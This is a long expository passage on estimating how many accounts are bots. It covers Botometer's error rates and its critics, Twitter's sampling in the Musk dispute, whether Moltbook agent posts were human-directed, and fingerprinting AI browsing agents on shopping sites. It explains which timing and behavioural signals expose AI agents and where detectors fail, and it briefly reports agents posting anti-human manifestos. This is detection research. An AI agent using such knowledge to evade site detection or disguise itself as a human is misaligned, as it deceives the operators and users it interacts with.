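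The researchers trained the forest on accounts that already had labels. An older set contained about 15,000 bots caught with decoy accounts and 16,000 verified humans. For a newer set, the researchers and four volunteers judged 3,000 profiles, spending about half a minute on each. They had examples to follow but no precise instructions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of accounts. If annotators make mistakes independently, and equally often on bots and people, 75% agreement implies that each annotator mislabels about 15% of accounts.

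To turn scores into a share, Varol and colleagues chose the cut-off that classified the labelled accounts most accurately and counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it. A random forest trained on the older set gave 9%, and one trained on the newer set gave up to 15%. The range therefore reflects differences between the two sets' examples of bots, and gives little indication of either estimate's margin of error. Varol and colleagues describe no correction for misclassified accounts.

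### What the error rates do to the count

The same paper reports that the classifier flagged 15% of the accounts that annotators had labelled human and missed 11% of those labelled bots. The table shows the results a raw count would give at those rates.

| True share of bots | Share flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | about 19% | about 24% |
| 15% | about 26% | about 51% |
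| 58% | 58% | 89% |

At these error rates, a platform with no bots would have 15% of its accounts flagged, which is the top of the published range. The raw count is right only when 58% of accounts are bots, because false flags and misses are then equal in number. The correction formula used for the admissions essays turns a flagged share of 15% into zero and a flagged share of 9% into a negative number. A share cannot be negative, so these error rates cannot have applied to the 14 million accounts as a whole.

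The researchers drew 300 test accounts from each tenth of the score scale to see how the classifier did across the whole range. Most people score around 0.1, so people with odd-looking accounts were far more common in the test than on Twitter, and the test overstated the false-positive rate.

When Varol and colleagues weighted each part of the scale by how many accounts fall there, the forest trained on the older set was 86% accurate. A program that calls every account human would do about as well, since it would be right 85% to 91% of the time if 9% to 15% of accounts are bots. An accuracy of 86% also leaves the share of bots very uncertain. If that accuracy holds at the cut-off that produced the 9% estimate, 14% of accounts are misclassified, and the true share could be as low as 5%, if every flagged account is human, or as high as 23%, if every error is a missed bot.

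### Inspecting the flagged accounts

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) re-examined two published bot counts. One, by Keller and Klinger, had reported that social bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German political parties during the 2017 election campaign. Keller and Klinger did not share their list of accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019 with the same Botometer cut-off of 0.76. Botometer flagged 51.8% of about 522,000 followers. Gallwitz and Kreil read the tweets of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, checked when and with which apps each had posted, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum.

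The other study, on tweets about vaccines, had counted 197,971 bots among 5.1 million accounts, and the researchers did share their list. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of the listed accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. People, including several paediatricians and a former director at the World Health Organization, ran 116 of the remaining 121. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. None of the 121 was a social bot in the critics' sense, which is an automated account that poses as a person to sway opinion.

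These results are strong evidence that most of the flags were false. By the rule of three, finding no bots in 109 flagged accounts means that bots made up at most about 2.8% of the 270,572 flagged followers, or 7,400 accounts. Keller and Klinger's percentage implied 83,000 bots. Similarly, checks of the 97 accounts that Botometer had flagged across two studies of the COVID-19 debate found one that was automated.

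Twitter may still have had bots. It suspends spam accounts, so the 11 accounts that had disappeared, 8% of the vaccine sample, were more likely than the rest to have been bots. Nobody has measured the power of inspection by hand either, and a bot that imitated a person well enough would pass. Gallwitz and Kreil also looked only at flagged accounts, so they could not count the bots that Botometer missed. In their own earlier check, Botometer had missed 61% of the openly declared bots in a public directory.

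Gallwitz and Kreil also object that the method is circular. To minimise errors, a classifier has to assume how common bots are, and moving the cut-off amounts to changing that assumption. Researchers who expect many bots can therefore choose a low cut-off, which labels more accounts as bots. Among the German party followers, a cut-off of 0.5 would have raised the share from 52% to 67%. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that there is little hope of estimating prevalence with such tools.

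Corrected counts of bot accounts can be more reliable than raw counts. The correction formula requires the error rates for the population being counted, but no assumption about the base rate. With the right error rates, any informative cut-off should give about the same answer. Botometer is hard to correct because its error rates vary drastically between populations. In May 2019 it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency as bots. If hardly any of the party followers it flagged were bots, it flagged about half of the human followers. The share of US Congress members it flagged fell from 47% in April 2018 to 0.4% a year later, perhaps because the developers had added them to the training data.

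### How Botometer's developers and others replied

The developers accept part of the criticism. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, warn against treating every account above an arbitrary cut-off as a bot. In early versions the score was the fraction of decision trees that voted "bot", and many users mistook it for a probability. The developers prefer comparing the distribution of scores in one group with that in a baseline group. If a study must classify each account, they suggest repeating the analysis at several cut-offs. For high accuracy on unfamiliar accounts, they recommend labelling a batch from the population under study and training a new classifier on it.

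The last piece of advice is the soundest, because labelled accounts from the right population also provide the error rates needed for a correction. Trying several cut-offs shows how much the estimate depends on the cut-off, but not which estimate is right. Comparing distributions works only if the humans in both groups would score alike. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) found in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* that they often don't, and that collections with the same ratio of bots to humans produced visibly different distributions.

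Since its third version, Botometer has also reported the probability that an account is automated, calculated with Bayes' rule. The developers set the base rate at 15%, the upper end of their own uncorrected 2017 estimate. If bots are ten times as likely as people to get a certain score, an account with that score has a 64% chance of being a bot when the base rate is 15%, 34% when it is 5% and 9% when it is 1%.

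Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. Just under half were openly declared bots or politicians, and annotators had labelled the rest for the 2017 study. They weighted the results as if 15% of accounts were bots. At Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, but Botometer found only 20% of all bots. At those rates, it would flag about 5% of all accounts, a third of the true share, so a strict cut-off can undercount bots just as a lax one can overcount them. Scores also changed from day to day, and 27% of the declared bots in the largest set crossed the cut-off at least once over the three months.

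Botometer's developers responded that some of the German politicians in the test might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a woman who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had not tweeted during the period. The two critics still consider the tool useful as one step in a manual investigation, and they acknowledge that the fourth version performs better overall. The developers trained that version partly on the critics' test accounts, so a good result on those accounts is not independent evidence.

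Training data also cause problems for bot detectors other than Botometer. MIT Sloan describes a study in which a simple off-the-shelf model distinguished bots from people with 99% accuracy on one standard dataset. Models that did well on one dataset were often not much better than guessing on another.

Ferrara (2022) gives the firmest defence of the published estimates in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*. Ferrara, who helped to develop Botometer, surveyed studies that put the share of spam or bot accounts between 9% and 21%, with an average of about 12.5%. He calls the estimates reliable and robust because they are consistent and most of the studies report accuracy above 80%. But studies that use the same tool or similar labels can agree because they share the same errors, and the 86% example shows that high accuracy does little to narrow the estimated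 share. Most of the surveyed studies also covered political arguments, which may attract more bots than the rest of the platform.

Some estimates count posts instead of accounts. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used a cut-off of 0.43, which had worked best on 206 hand-checked accounts. According to Ferrara's summary, Pew found that suspected bots posted 66% of tweeted links to popular websites. Bots could post that many links while making up a small share of accounts if they post constantly. The 500 most active suspected bots alone posted 22% of the links to popular news sites.

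Power also depends on the type of bot, which complicates any single estimate. In one test described in Ferrara's survey, an early version of Botometer caught 97% of a set of fake followers but under 8% of the accounts on a list that another detector had compiled. Suppose a tool with a 2% false-positive rate flags 5% of accounts. The true share of bots is about 3% if they are all like the fake followers, and about 53% if they are all like the accounts on the list. A later version did better on that list, and some of the listed accounts may have been people, but nobody knows the real mix of bots on the platform.

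### Twitter's figure of under 5%

In its annual report for 2021, Twitter estimated, without using a classifier, that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day through a website or app able to show advertisements. The estimate became central to a lawsuit in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw. According to the court papers in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter.

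Musk called the sample meagre, since 100 accounts are less than 0.00005% of daily users. Twitter correctly replied that this was an elementary statistical error. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 9,000 accounts and a true bot share of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.45 percentage points. If the true share had been 10%, as Musk alleged, the share in a sample of that size would practically never have been below 5%.

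Sampling error therefore could not have made the estimate badly wrong, but reviewers overlooking spam accounts could have, whatever the sample size. Twitter did not publish the exact share of accounts its reviewers labelled as false or spam, so the next table uses an assumed figure of 4%.

| Share of spam accounts that reviewers catch | True share if they never mislabel a genuine account | True share if they mislabel 1% of genuine accounts |
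|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

For Musk's 10% to be right, the reviewers would have had to miss more than half of all spam accounts. They were better placed than outside researchers to avoid that. In Twitter's *Correspondence with SEC* (2022), the company's lawyers told the US financial regulator that several trained reviewers judged each account independently, using private data such as contact information and how the account had been registered. Independent reviews catch one person's mistake, but not a spam account that looks genuine to everyone. The letter gives no error rates for the reviewers.

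Musk's figure had weaker support. His experts ran Botometer on accounts that had visibly tweeted or liked something in the first week of July 2022 and concluded that a third of them might be false or spam. About 70% of daily users do neither, and the experts assumed that all of these were genuine. A third of the remaining 30% gave them a "conservative" minimum of 10%. The assumption about silent users favoured Twitter, but the third was a raw count, not corrected for Botometer's errors. If Botometer detected 89% of bots, correcting for a false-positive rate of 22% would lower the minimum to 5%, and its false-positive rate on the staff of the German news agency had been higher than that. Twitter also objected that the data included accounts outside its daily-user count, that Musk had not disclosed his cut-off, and that Botometer had earlier rated Musk himself a likely bot.

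On 25 August 2022 the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, called Musk's requests for data "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021. The company also had to produce documents showing how it had selected them (McCormick, 2022, *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*). This made statistical sense, because a second team could relabel the accounts and measure how often the first had mislabelled them. Musk completed the purchase in October, before a trial could test either side's number.

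### Different populations and different bots

The two camps also counted different things. Twitter counted accounts as false or spam if they broke its rules on spam and manipulation, while Botometer was built to find automation. Twitter's rules allow a bot that announces earthquakes but prohibit a person from running fifty fake accounts by hand. Even what counts as automated is unclear, and Varol and colleagues left open how to label accounts that software runs under some human supervision.

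The populations also differ. Varol and colleagues studied accounts that posted about once a day or more, while most of Twitter's daily users only read. If 30% of daily users posted, 15% of those were bots, and none of the silent accounts were, bots would make up 4.5% of all daily users. The top of the academic range and Twitter's "fewer than 5%" could then both be correct. This calculation is simplified, since the figures are years apart and some silent accounts are bought fake followers.

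In a count of bots across the whole platform, the definition of a bot can easily matter more than the choice of detector. Gallwitz and Kreil say that the exact definition makes no difference to their findings, and the criticisms in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) likewise hold for any definition. This is true of false positives such as the paediatricians, who are not bots under any definition.

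### Accounts run by language models

None of these prevalence figures measures how many accounts a language model runs. By 2024, Yang and colleagues noted evidence that operators had begun to use advanced AI tools, which made their bots harder to detect. Older bots were often easy to spot because they repeated fixed phrases or copied other people's posts, but a language model can write something new each time. X also ended free access to its data in 2023, and many research projects stopped. Without a fresh sample of accounts of known origin, nobody outside the company can measure a detector's current error rates on the platform.

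An account offers more evidence than a single post. Suppose a text detector flags 5% of short posts by people and 15% of those by a language model, which makes it nearly useless on a single post. Across 200 independent posts, a person would get about 10 flags and a model about 30. An investigator who acts only on accounts with at least 24 flags would wrongly accuse fewer than one typical person in 10,000 and still catch about 90% of the model-run accounts.

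The test assumes that a human account belongs to a typical writer. Someone who writes stiffly, or who has a chatbot translate every post, might also set off the detector 15% of the time, and the test would flag that person's account as often as a model's. If one person in 1,000 sets off the detector that often, the false-positive rate rises to about one in 1,000, more than ten times the intended level. Reading more of each person's posts would not lower it. The investigator would have to know how much people differ from one another, which requires data from many human accounts.

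Other kinds of evidence, such as timing, can help when more text cannot. Varol and colleagues' annotators saw retweeting every message from another account within seconds as an obvious sign of automation. A person with a stiff prose style is no more likely than anyone else to do that, so timing adds information that the wording lacks. Bot-makers also know that timing can expose a bot, and Ferrara lists tools that pause an account at night to imitate sleep.

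Yang and colleagues point to groups of accounts as another source of evidence. Accounts that look normal individually may share the same links in the same order, which unconnected people would rarely do by chance. Such a pattern can reveal that one operator runs a hundred accounts, but paid staff following a script can produce it as well as software can. Even conclusive evidence that accounts act together may therefore fail to show that a machine writes their posts.

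## Moltbook: autonomous agents or people directing them

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Every account is supposed to be software, so the question is who decided what it would post, whereas on Twitter it was whether software or a person ran the account. Within days, agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated whether they were conscious and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Sceptics suspected that people had told the agents what to write.

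Moltbook looks like Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and votes. By late March it reported about 2.4 million posts and 14 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Humans are "welcome to observe", according to its homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but they could do much more. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent.

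### How a post comes about

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools on its owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. The agent then reads Moltbook's instructions, browses the feed and may write something. Owners can also tell an agent in a chat to post about a particular subject, or bypass the agent and post text themselves with the account's key.

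Owners influence even the scheduled posts, because their standing instructions go into the model's prompt every time. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, each on a fixed schedule. For four of the agents, they changed only the file that describes the agent's personality. Posts and comments averaged 9 words from an agent told to speak rarely, 92 from one with the default file, and 261 from one with a talkative, explanatory personality.

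"Autonomous" can therefore mean that nobody prompted a particular post, or that nobody shaped what the agent would say. The timing of posts can at best provide evidence that nobody prompted them.

### A test based on regular timing

Li reasoned that an agent posting at every heartbeat leaves even gaps between its posts, while a person who prompts it on a whim leaves uneven ones. Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days and calculated each account's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 if all gaps are equal, close to 1 for a long series of posts at purely random times, and above 1 for bursts separated by long silences.

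Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between undecided. Of the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as undecided. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to be classed.

To find out who started the viral stories, Li searched for the first account to use the keywords of each of six themes. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency were all above 1.0, and the first to post anti-human content was at 0.88. Li could not classify the other two accounts from their timing. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

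Four accounts are too few to support that conclusion. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous ones 51% of the time (0.847⁴). At least three of the four will be above 1.0 about 39% of the time. By this measure, the accounts that started the viral themes look like other accounts on Moltbook.

### Five posts, four gaps

The null hypothesis is that a person directed the account's posts, so a false positive is a human-directed account that the test classes as autonomous. Li had no accounts of known origin and so could not measure the false positive rate. The rate can still be calculated for one simple case, in which a person prompts posts at random times with exponentially distributed gaps between them.

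Five posts have only four gaps between them. If the posts are timed at random, every way of dividing the total time among those gaps is equally likely. Each division can be represented as a point in a tetrahedron, with four equal gaps at the centre. The coefficient is below 0.5 for points inside a ball around that centre. The ball fills 13% of the tetrahedron, so randomly timed posts have a 13% chance of a coefficient that low. The chance is 20% if the analyst calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of gaps instead of one fewer. Both conventions are common, and the two software libraries that Li used have different defaults.

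| Posts by the account | Chance of "autonomous" (dividing by gaps minus one) | Chance of "autonomous" (dividing by gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 10 | about 2% | about 3% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | about 0.1% |

The label is therefore weak evidence of autonomy when an account has the shortest permitted history. It would multiply the odds of autonomy by only five to eight, even if every autonomous agent scored below 0.5.

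This does not refute the whole study. The problem nearly disappears for accounts with at least twenty posts, and people who post in bursts would be misclassified as autonomous less often than people who post at random. But short histories must be common in the sample, because the 9,838 accounts averaged at most 23 posts each. Setting the minimum at twenty posts would have removed most errors of this kind but left even more accounts unclassified.

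### Autonomous agents with irregular records

The opposite error, classing an autonomous agent as human-influenced, matters more for Li's main finding. An agent that wakes on schedule may not post every time. If it posts at each check-in with independent probability p, its coefficient of variation in the long run is √(1 − p), which is 0.71 if it posts at half of its check-ins and 0.87 if it posts at a quarter. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only for agents that post at more than three-quarters of their check-ins, so the test has little power to identify the others as autonomous.

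The length of the heartbeat affects how many check-ins an agent skips. Li puts the interval at four hours or more, which allows at most six check-ins a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Moltbook instruction to check every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent that posts once per check-in could not reach that rate on a four-hour cycle, but on a half-hour cycle it could do so while skipping three-quarters of its check-ins.

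Interruptions also make timing irregular. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that an agent may post off schedule because another user mentioned it, because it is retrying after a rate limit, or because its owner's laptop was off. Lewis concludes that regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing is only suggestive.

A single long interruption can be enough to change an account's class, as the last row of the next table shows.

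| What produces the posts | Coefficient of variation | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posting every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person's script sending prepared texts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent checking every four hours and posting half the time | 0.71 | Undecided |
| An agent posting every four hours for two weeks, with one 44-hour gap | 1.02 | Human-influenced |

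Li reports such an interruption, a 44-hour shutdown of the whole forum after the security breach. The method discards gaps of less than a second but does not remove the gap left by the shutdown. It would therefore have classed as human-influenced any agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown. Most accounts first posted after the restart, so the shutdown can't explain the whole 54.8%.

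The share of accounts classed as autonomous also depends on how long Li observed them. Over three-day windows after the restart, it was 47.9% and later 39.3%, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. Li attributes the difference to longer observation revealing that some accounts only seemed regular. But a regular agent is also more likely to be interrupted during a longer window, and accounts with fewer posts in a shorter window can look regular by chance. Any of these effects would lower the autonomous share as the window grows.

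### The shutdown as a check on the test

Li used the shutdown as the main check on the timing test. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, while Li gives the overall figure as 36.9%. Li took this as confirmation that people were directing the irregular accounts, and that these people noticed the restart and came back first.

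The shutdown itself could have produced that pattern. An account that posted before the shutdown and returned straight afterwards has a long gap in its record, which raises its coefficient, while an account that joined later has no such gap. The early returners would therefore look more irregular than the rest even if timing had nothing to do with human direction. Every agent also needed a person to reconnect it, so a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, regardless of what the agent did on its own afterwards.

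Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. The comparison figure of 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% reported elsewhere for irregular accounts. Li explains the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did, but the test was supposed to be confirmed by people resuming first. The stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) downloaded Moltbook posts for *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* on 2 February, in the middle of the supposed shutdown, and Lewis quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

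Li also used the shutdown to compare what agents posted before and after it. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li took as a sign that it had depended on people. But the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that drop to a disruption to Moltbook's own suggested topics. Trends also fade over time on any forum, so a decline alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

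### Clues that do not agree

Post content and account ownership could also have supported the timing test. Li scored posts for features such as promotional language, and sorted the owners' Twitter accounts by follower count and by whether their names looked machine-generated. Neither content nor ownership was significantly associated with timing, and the strength of association was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1.

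Li interprets this to mean that the three signals capture separate aspects of behaviour. If so, they can't all be good measures of whether a person directed the account. Signals that depend on the same hidden fact are associated even if their errors are independent. Suppose that people direct half of all accounts, and that each of two signals appears in 70% of directed accounts and 30% of autonomous ones. The association between the two signals would be 0.16, four times what Li found.

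An association near zero means that either at least one clue is almost uninformative about human direction or the clues respond to different kinds of it. For example, an owner might have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. Either way, an investigator cannot combine the clues into a stronger case against an account, as they could with two independent clues to the same fact.

### Faster than anyone can type

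Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same coefficient in their April 2026 study but reached a very different conclusion, that programs were acting in rapid batches with pauses in between. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day period, 99 had irregular timing. On Li's reasoning, people were probably prompting them, but the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and 26% of all gaps were shorter than a second. The most active agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

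The 99% is not directly comparable with Li's 54.8% because it covers only the busiest accounts, counts comments as well as posts, and uses a cut-off of 0.7. Even so, it shows that highly irregular timing is common among accounts that no person could be operating by hand.

Lewis found similar speeds in agents that wrote at length about their own situation. An agent named eudaemon_0 posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, within a thousandth of a second of each other. Another, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Li traced the consciousness theme to a post about error correction in several fields. That description fits Dominus's post "Error Correction is Everywhere". If it is the same post, one of the irregular accounts Li used to argue for human origins was at least partly automated.

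Such speeds rule out someone typing each comment as it appears. Lewis takes them to rule out any human puppeteer, but a person can write texts in advance, or have a model generate them to order, and let a program send them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports coordinated spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. An owner can also influence the subject of posts that an agent writes automatically. Eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its owner was using it to build a security tool for agents.

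Timing can show much more clearly whether accounts are working together. Li found four accounts that produced 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This is strong evidence that they shared an operator or script, but it doesn't show whether a person chose the words.

The time of day at which agents post is harder to interpret. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that all of the 20 most active agents posted more at some hours than at others, and several posted almost entirely within two to six hours of the day. Such a pattern would appear if an owner prompted the agent in the evening, but also if the owner never prompted it and switched the computer on only in the evening.

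### When more posts cannot help

An investigator who has only five posts from an account can wait for more. After twenty posts, a person posting at random times will almost never be mistaken for an agent that posts at regular intervals. But waiting doesn't help identify a person who uses a script to post every four hours, because the account's timing will match such an agent's however many posts there are.

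Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that this problem extends to every kind of evidence visible on the forum. They give each post a hidden value, 0 if the agent produced it autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. Observers see the text, time, community, votes and replies. For any post an agent might make by itself, the agent's owner could have written a private instruction that leads to the same post at the same time. Observers never see these instructions, so both values fit all the evidence they have.

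Statisticians call such a value non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. The ceiling on detectors leads to the same conclusion. If directed and autonomous posts have the same distribution, the total variation distance between them is 0, so the power of any test equals its false-positive rate. More posts can help a test detect a small difference between distributions, but not when the distributions are identical.

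In Li's figures, for example, about 10% of posts before the shutdown touched on consciousness. The models may have chosen the subject a tenth of the time without any owner asking for it, or owners may have ordered every one of those posts. Another million posts would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, met the same difficulty when they searched posts from April and May for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 accounts made any, and two accounts wrote 44% of them. Cha and Kim could narrow the source down to a few accounts, but could not tell whether those accounts were pursuing a cause or had instructions or training that favoured the subject. They also could not verify that all the accounts were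 non-human.

### How far the argument goes

Zerhoudi and colleagues present their argument as a conjecture. It starts from the fact that a suitable instruction could exist, which shows only that direction is possible, not that it is as likely as autonomy. If investigators knew that agents produce a certain kind of post unprompted ten times as often as owners order one, such a post would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of autonomy, even though an owner could have ordered it.

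On Moltbook, nobody knows these rates. If owners could be giving any instructions, at any frequency, the data are consistent with any share of posts being directed. The conjecture therefore holds for an observer who has only public posts and knows nothing about how owners behave, but it does not rule out attribution with better information about owners.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also treat direction as all or nothing, and argue that if the two extremes look alike, finer distinctions are impossible. But owners intervene to very different degrees. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners and found that about 94% had changed their agent's setup, most of them at least weekly. One owner they interviewed broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance when it became repetitive. Another barely cared what his agent said as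 long as it earned votes. The survey covered only owners of fairly distinctive agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a valid response, so owners in general may intervene less. Many posts by the surveyed owners' agents would not fit either label, "autonomous" or "directed".

### Evidence that could answer the question

A very fast reaction is one exception that Zerhoudi and colleagues allow, and researchers who study intruders on servers also look at response times. A slow reaction is no evidence either way, but if an agent comments on a news event ten seconds after it breaks, its owner had no time to write a new instruction. The owner may still have told the agent in advance to comment on any news of that kind.

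In *Form Without Function*, the median first comment on a Moltbook post arrived after 55 seconds, and a tenth of first comments arrived within about 6 seconds. But the comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, so it is hard to show that a fast comment was a response to anything in the post.

Differences between groups are another exception, because they can be measured even when no single post can be attributed. *Behind the Prompt* sorted accounts by signals such as a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The better-verified accounts received 1.6 times as many upvotes and posted at less regular times. Part of the difference in regularity may come from short histories, since the poorly verified group had far more one-off accounts.

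Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, and found that agents tended to resemble their own owners more than other people. The resemblance also held for agents without a public description, so it probably does not come only from what owners wrote there. Some of the tweets date from after the agents had started posting, so the agents may have slightly influenced their owners. The finding shows that owners influence their agents overall, but it does not identify which posts they ordered.

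Researchers would need known error rates to turn a group difference into a share of directed posts. The admissions researchers could measure theirs on old applications. Moltbook has no equivalent of those applications, but researchers could create one by running their own agents, prompting some by hand and leaving others alone. Wilson and colleagues showed that this is practical by running thirteen agents, although they triggered all of them on a schedule.

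Disclosed instructions are the third exception. With an agent's files, an investigator could run the same model on the same feed many times and count how often it produces something like the disputed post. If no such post appears in 300 independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the chance per run. That would not prove that a person ordered the post, because the agents in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had about 400 sessions each in a week, and a post with a 1% chance per session would be expected about four times in that many sessions.

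Personality files also leave out what an owner typed into a chat that day, and Lewis notes that some agents can edit their own files. A record of what triggered each post, a heartbeat or a message from the owner, would directly show whether the owner prompted it. But OpenClaw usually runs on equipment the owner controls, so an owner accused of staging a post could alter the record before anyone else saw it.

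## AI shopping and browsing agents in website records

Readers of Moltbook see only finished posts, but a website can also record how a visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Online shops are increasingly interested in these records because AI agents can now search a shop, compare products and fill a basket for their users, and many work inside an ordinary browser on the customer's own computer. For a shop, the null hypothesis is that the customer operated the browser, and a false positive is mistaking a customer for an agent.

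### What a site can record

Every visit leaves network details, such as the address it came from and the way the browser set up the encrypted connection. A script on the page can also read properties of the browser, including screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, which together make up a browser fingerprint. The same script can log each key press, scroll and mouse movement to form a behavioural fingerprint.

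In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to find out which of these records distinguish agents from people. Visitors had to book a flight, put three keyboards in a shopping basket and reply to a forum thread. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as human or as one of the seven agents. They tested it on the rest using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines power with the share of flags that are correct.

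Browser properties alone gave an F1 of 0.82. Some agents were easy to recognise, such as ChatGPT's agent, which always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. But OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac, because the fingerprint mostly reflected the Mac. Behaviour alone gave an F1 above 0.999, and adding browser properties gave a perfect score.

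| Behaviour | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time between keys | 120 milliseconds on average | 0.6 to 9.5 milliseconds when typing, but several pasted or filled in text instead |
| Mouse | A continuous path to the target | A jump straight to the target |
| Scrolling | Long and varied | Separate jumps, usually shorter |
| Delete key | Used to correct mistakes | Two agents pressed it about as often as students |

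Network details were less useful in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether visits could be attributed to particular agents. Six agents each visited a set of seven test pages 30 times, and 30 people visited once each. A classifier given only details of how the connection was set up never identified Google's Gemini agent, whose connections looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT. Using behaviour alone, another classifier identified every agent and every person correctly.

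Both perfect results are partly due to the design of the tests. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the people were told to finish every page. The classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could have separated those four agents from people without using typing or mouse movement, but a shop has no equivalent page.

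Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on new tasks by training it on two tasks and testing it on the third. The F1 from behavioural features alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser properties kept it between 0.93 and 0.97, but the same computers appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may have been identifying the machines. This limits the result because a shop's customers may well use computers that were not in the training data.

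The behavioural classifier also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score, and most agents had finished by then. Adding browser properties reduced this to about one minute.

### Agents that a detector was not trained on

Wang and colleagues also ran the seven agents against the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, while FP-Agent detected all seven.

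That comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of the seven agents. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself. The result shows that the free controls miss agents that don't announce themselves. It does not show how FP-Agent would perform on agents outside its training set, which Wang and colleagues did not design it to recognise.

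In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate people from simulated bots of an older kind, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. The training data included no AI agents. One classifier detected every agent session. The other three labelled 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, so their power was between 61% and 70%.

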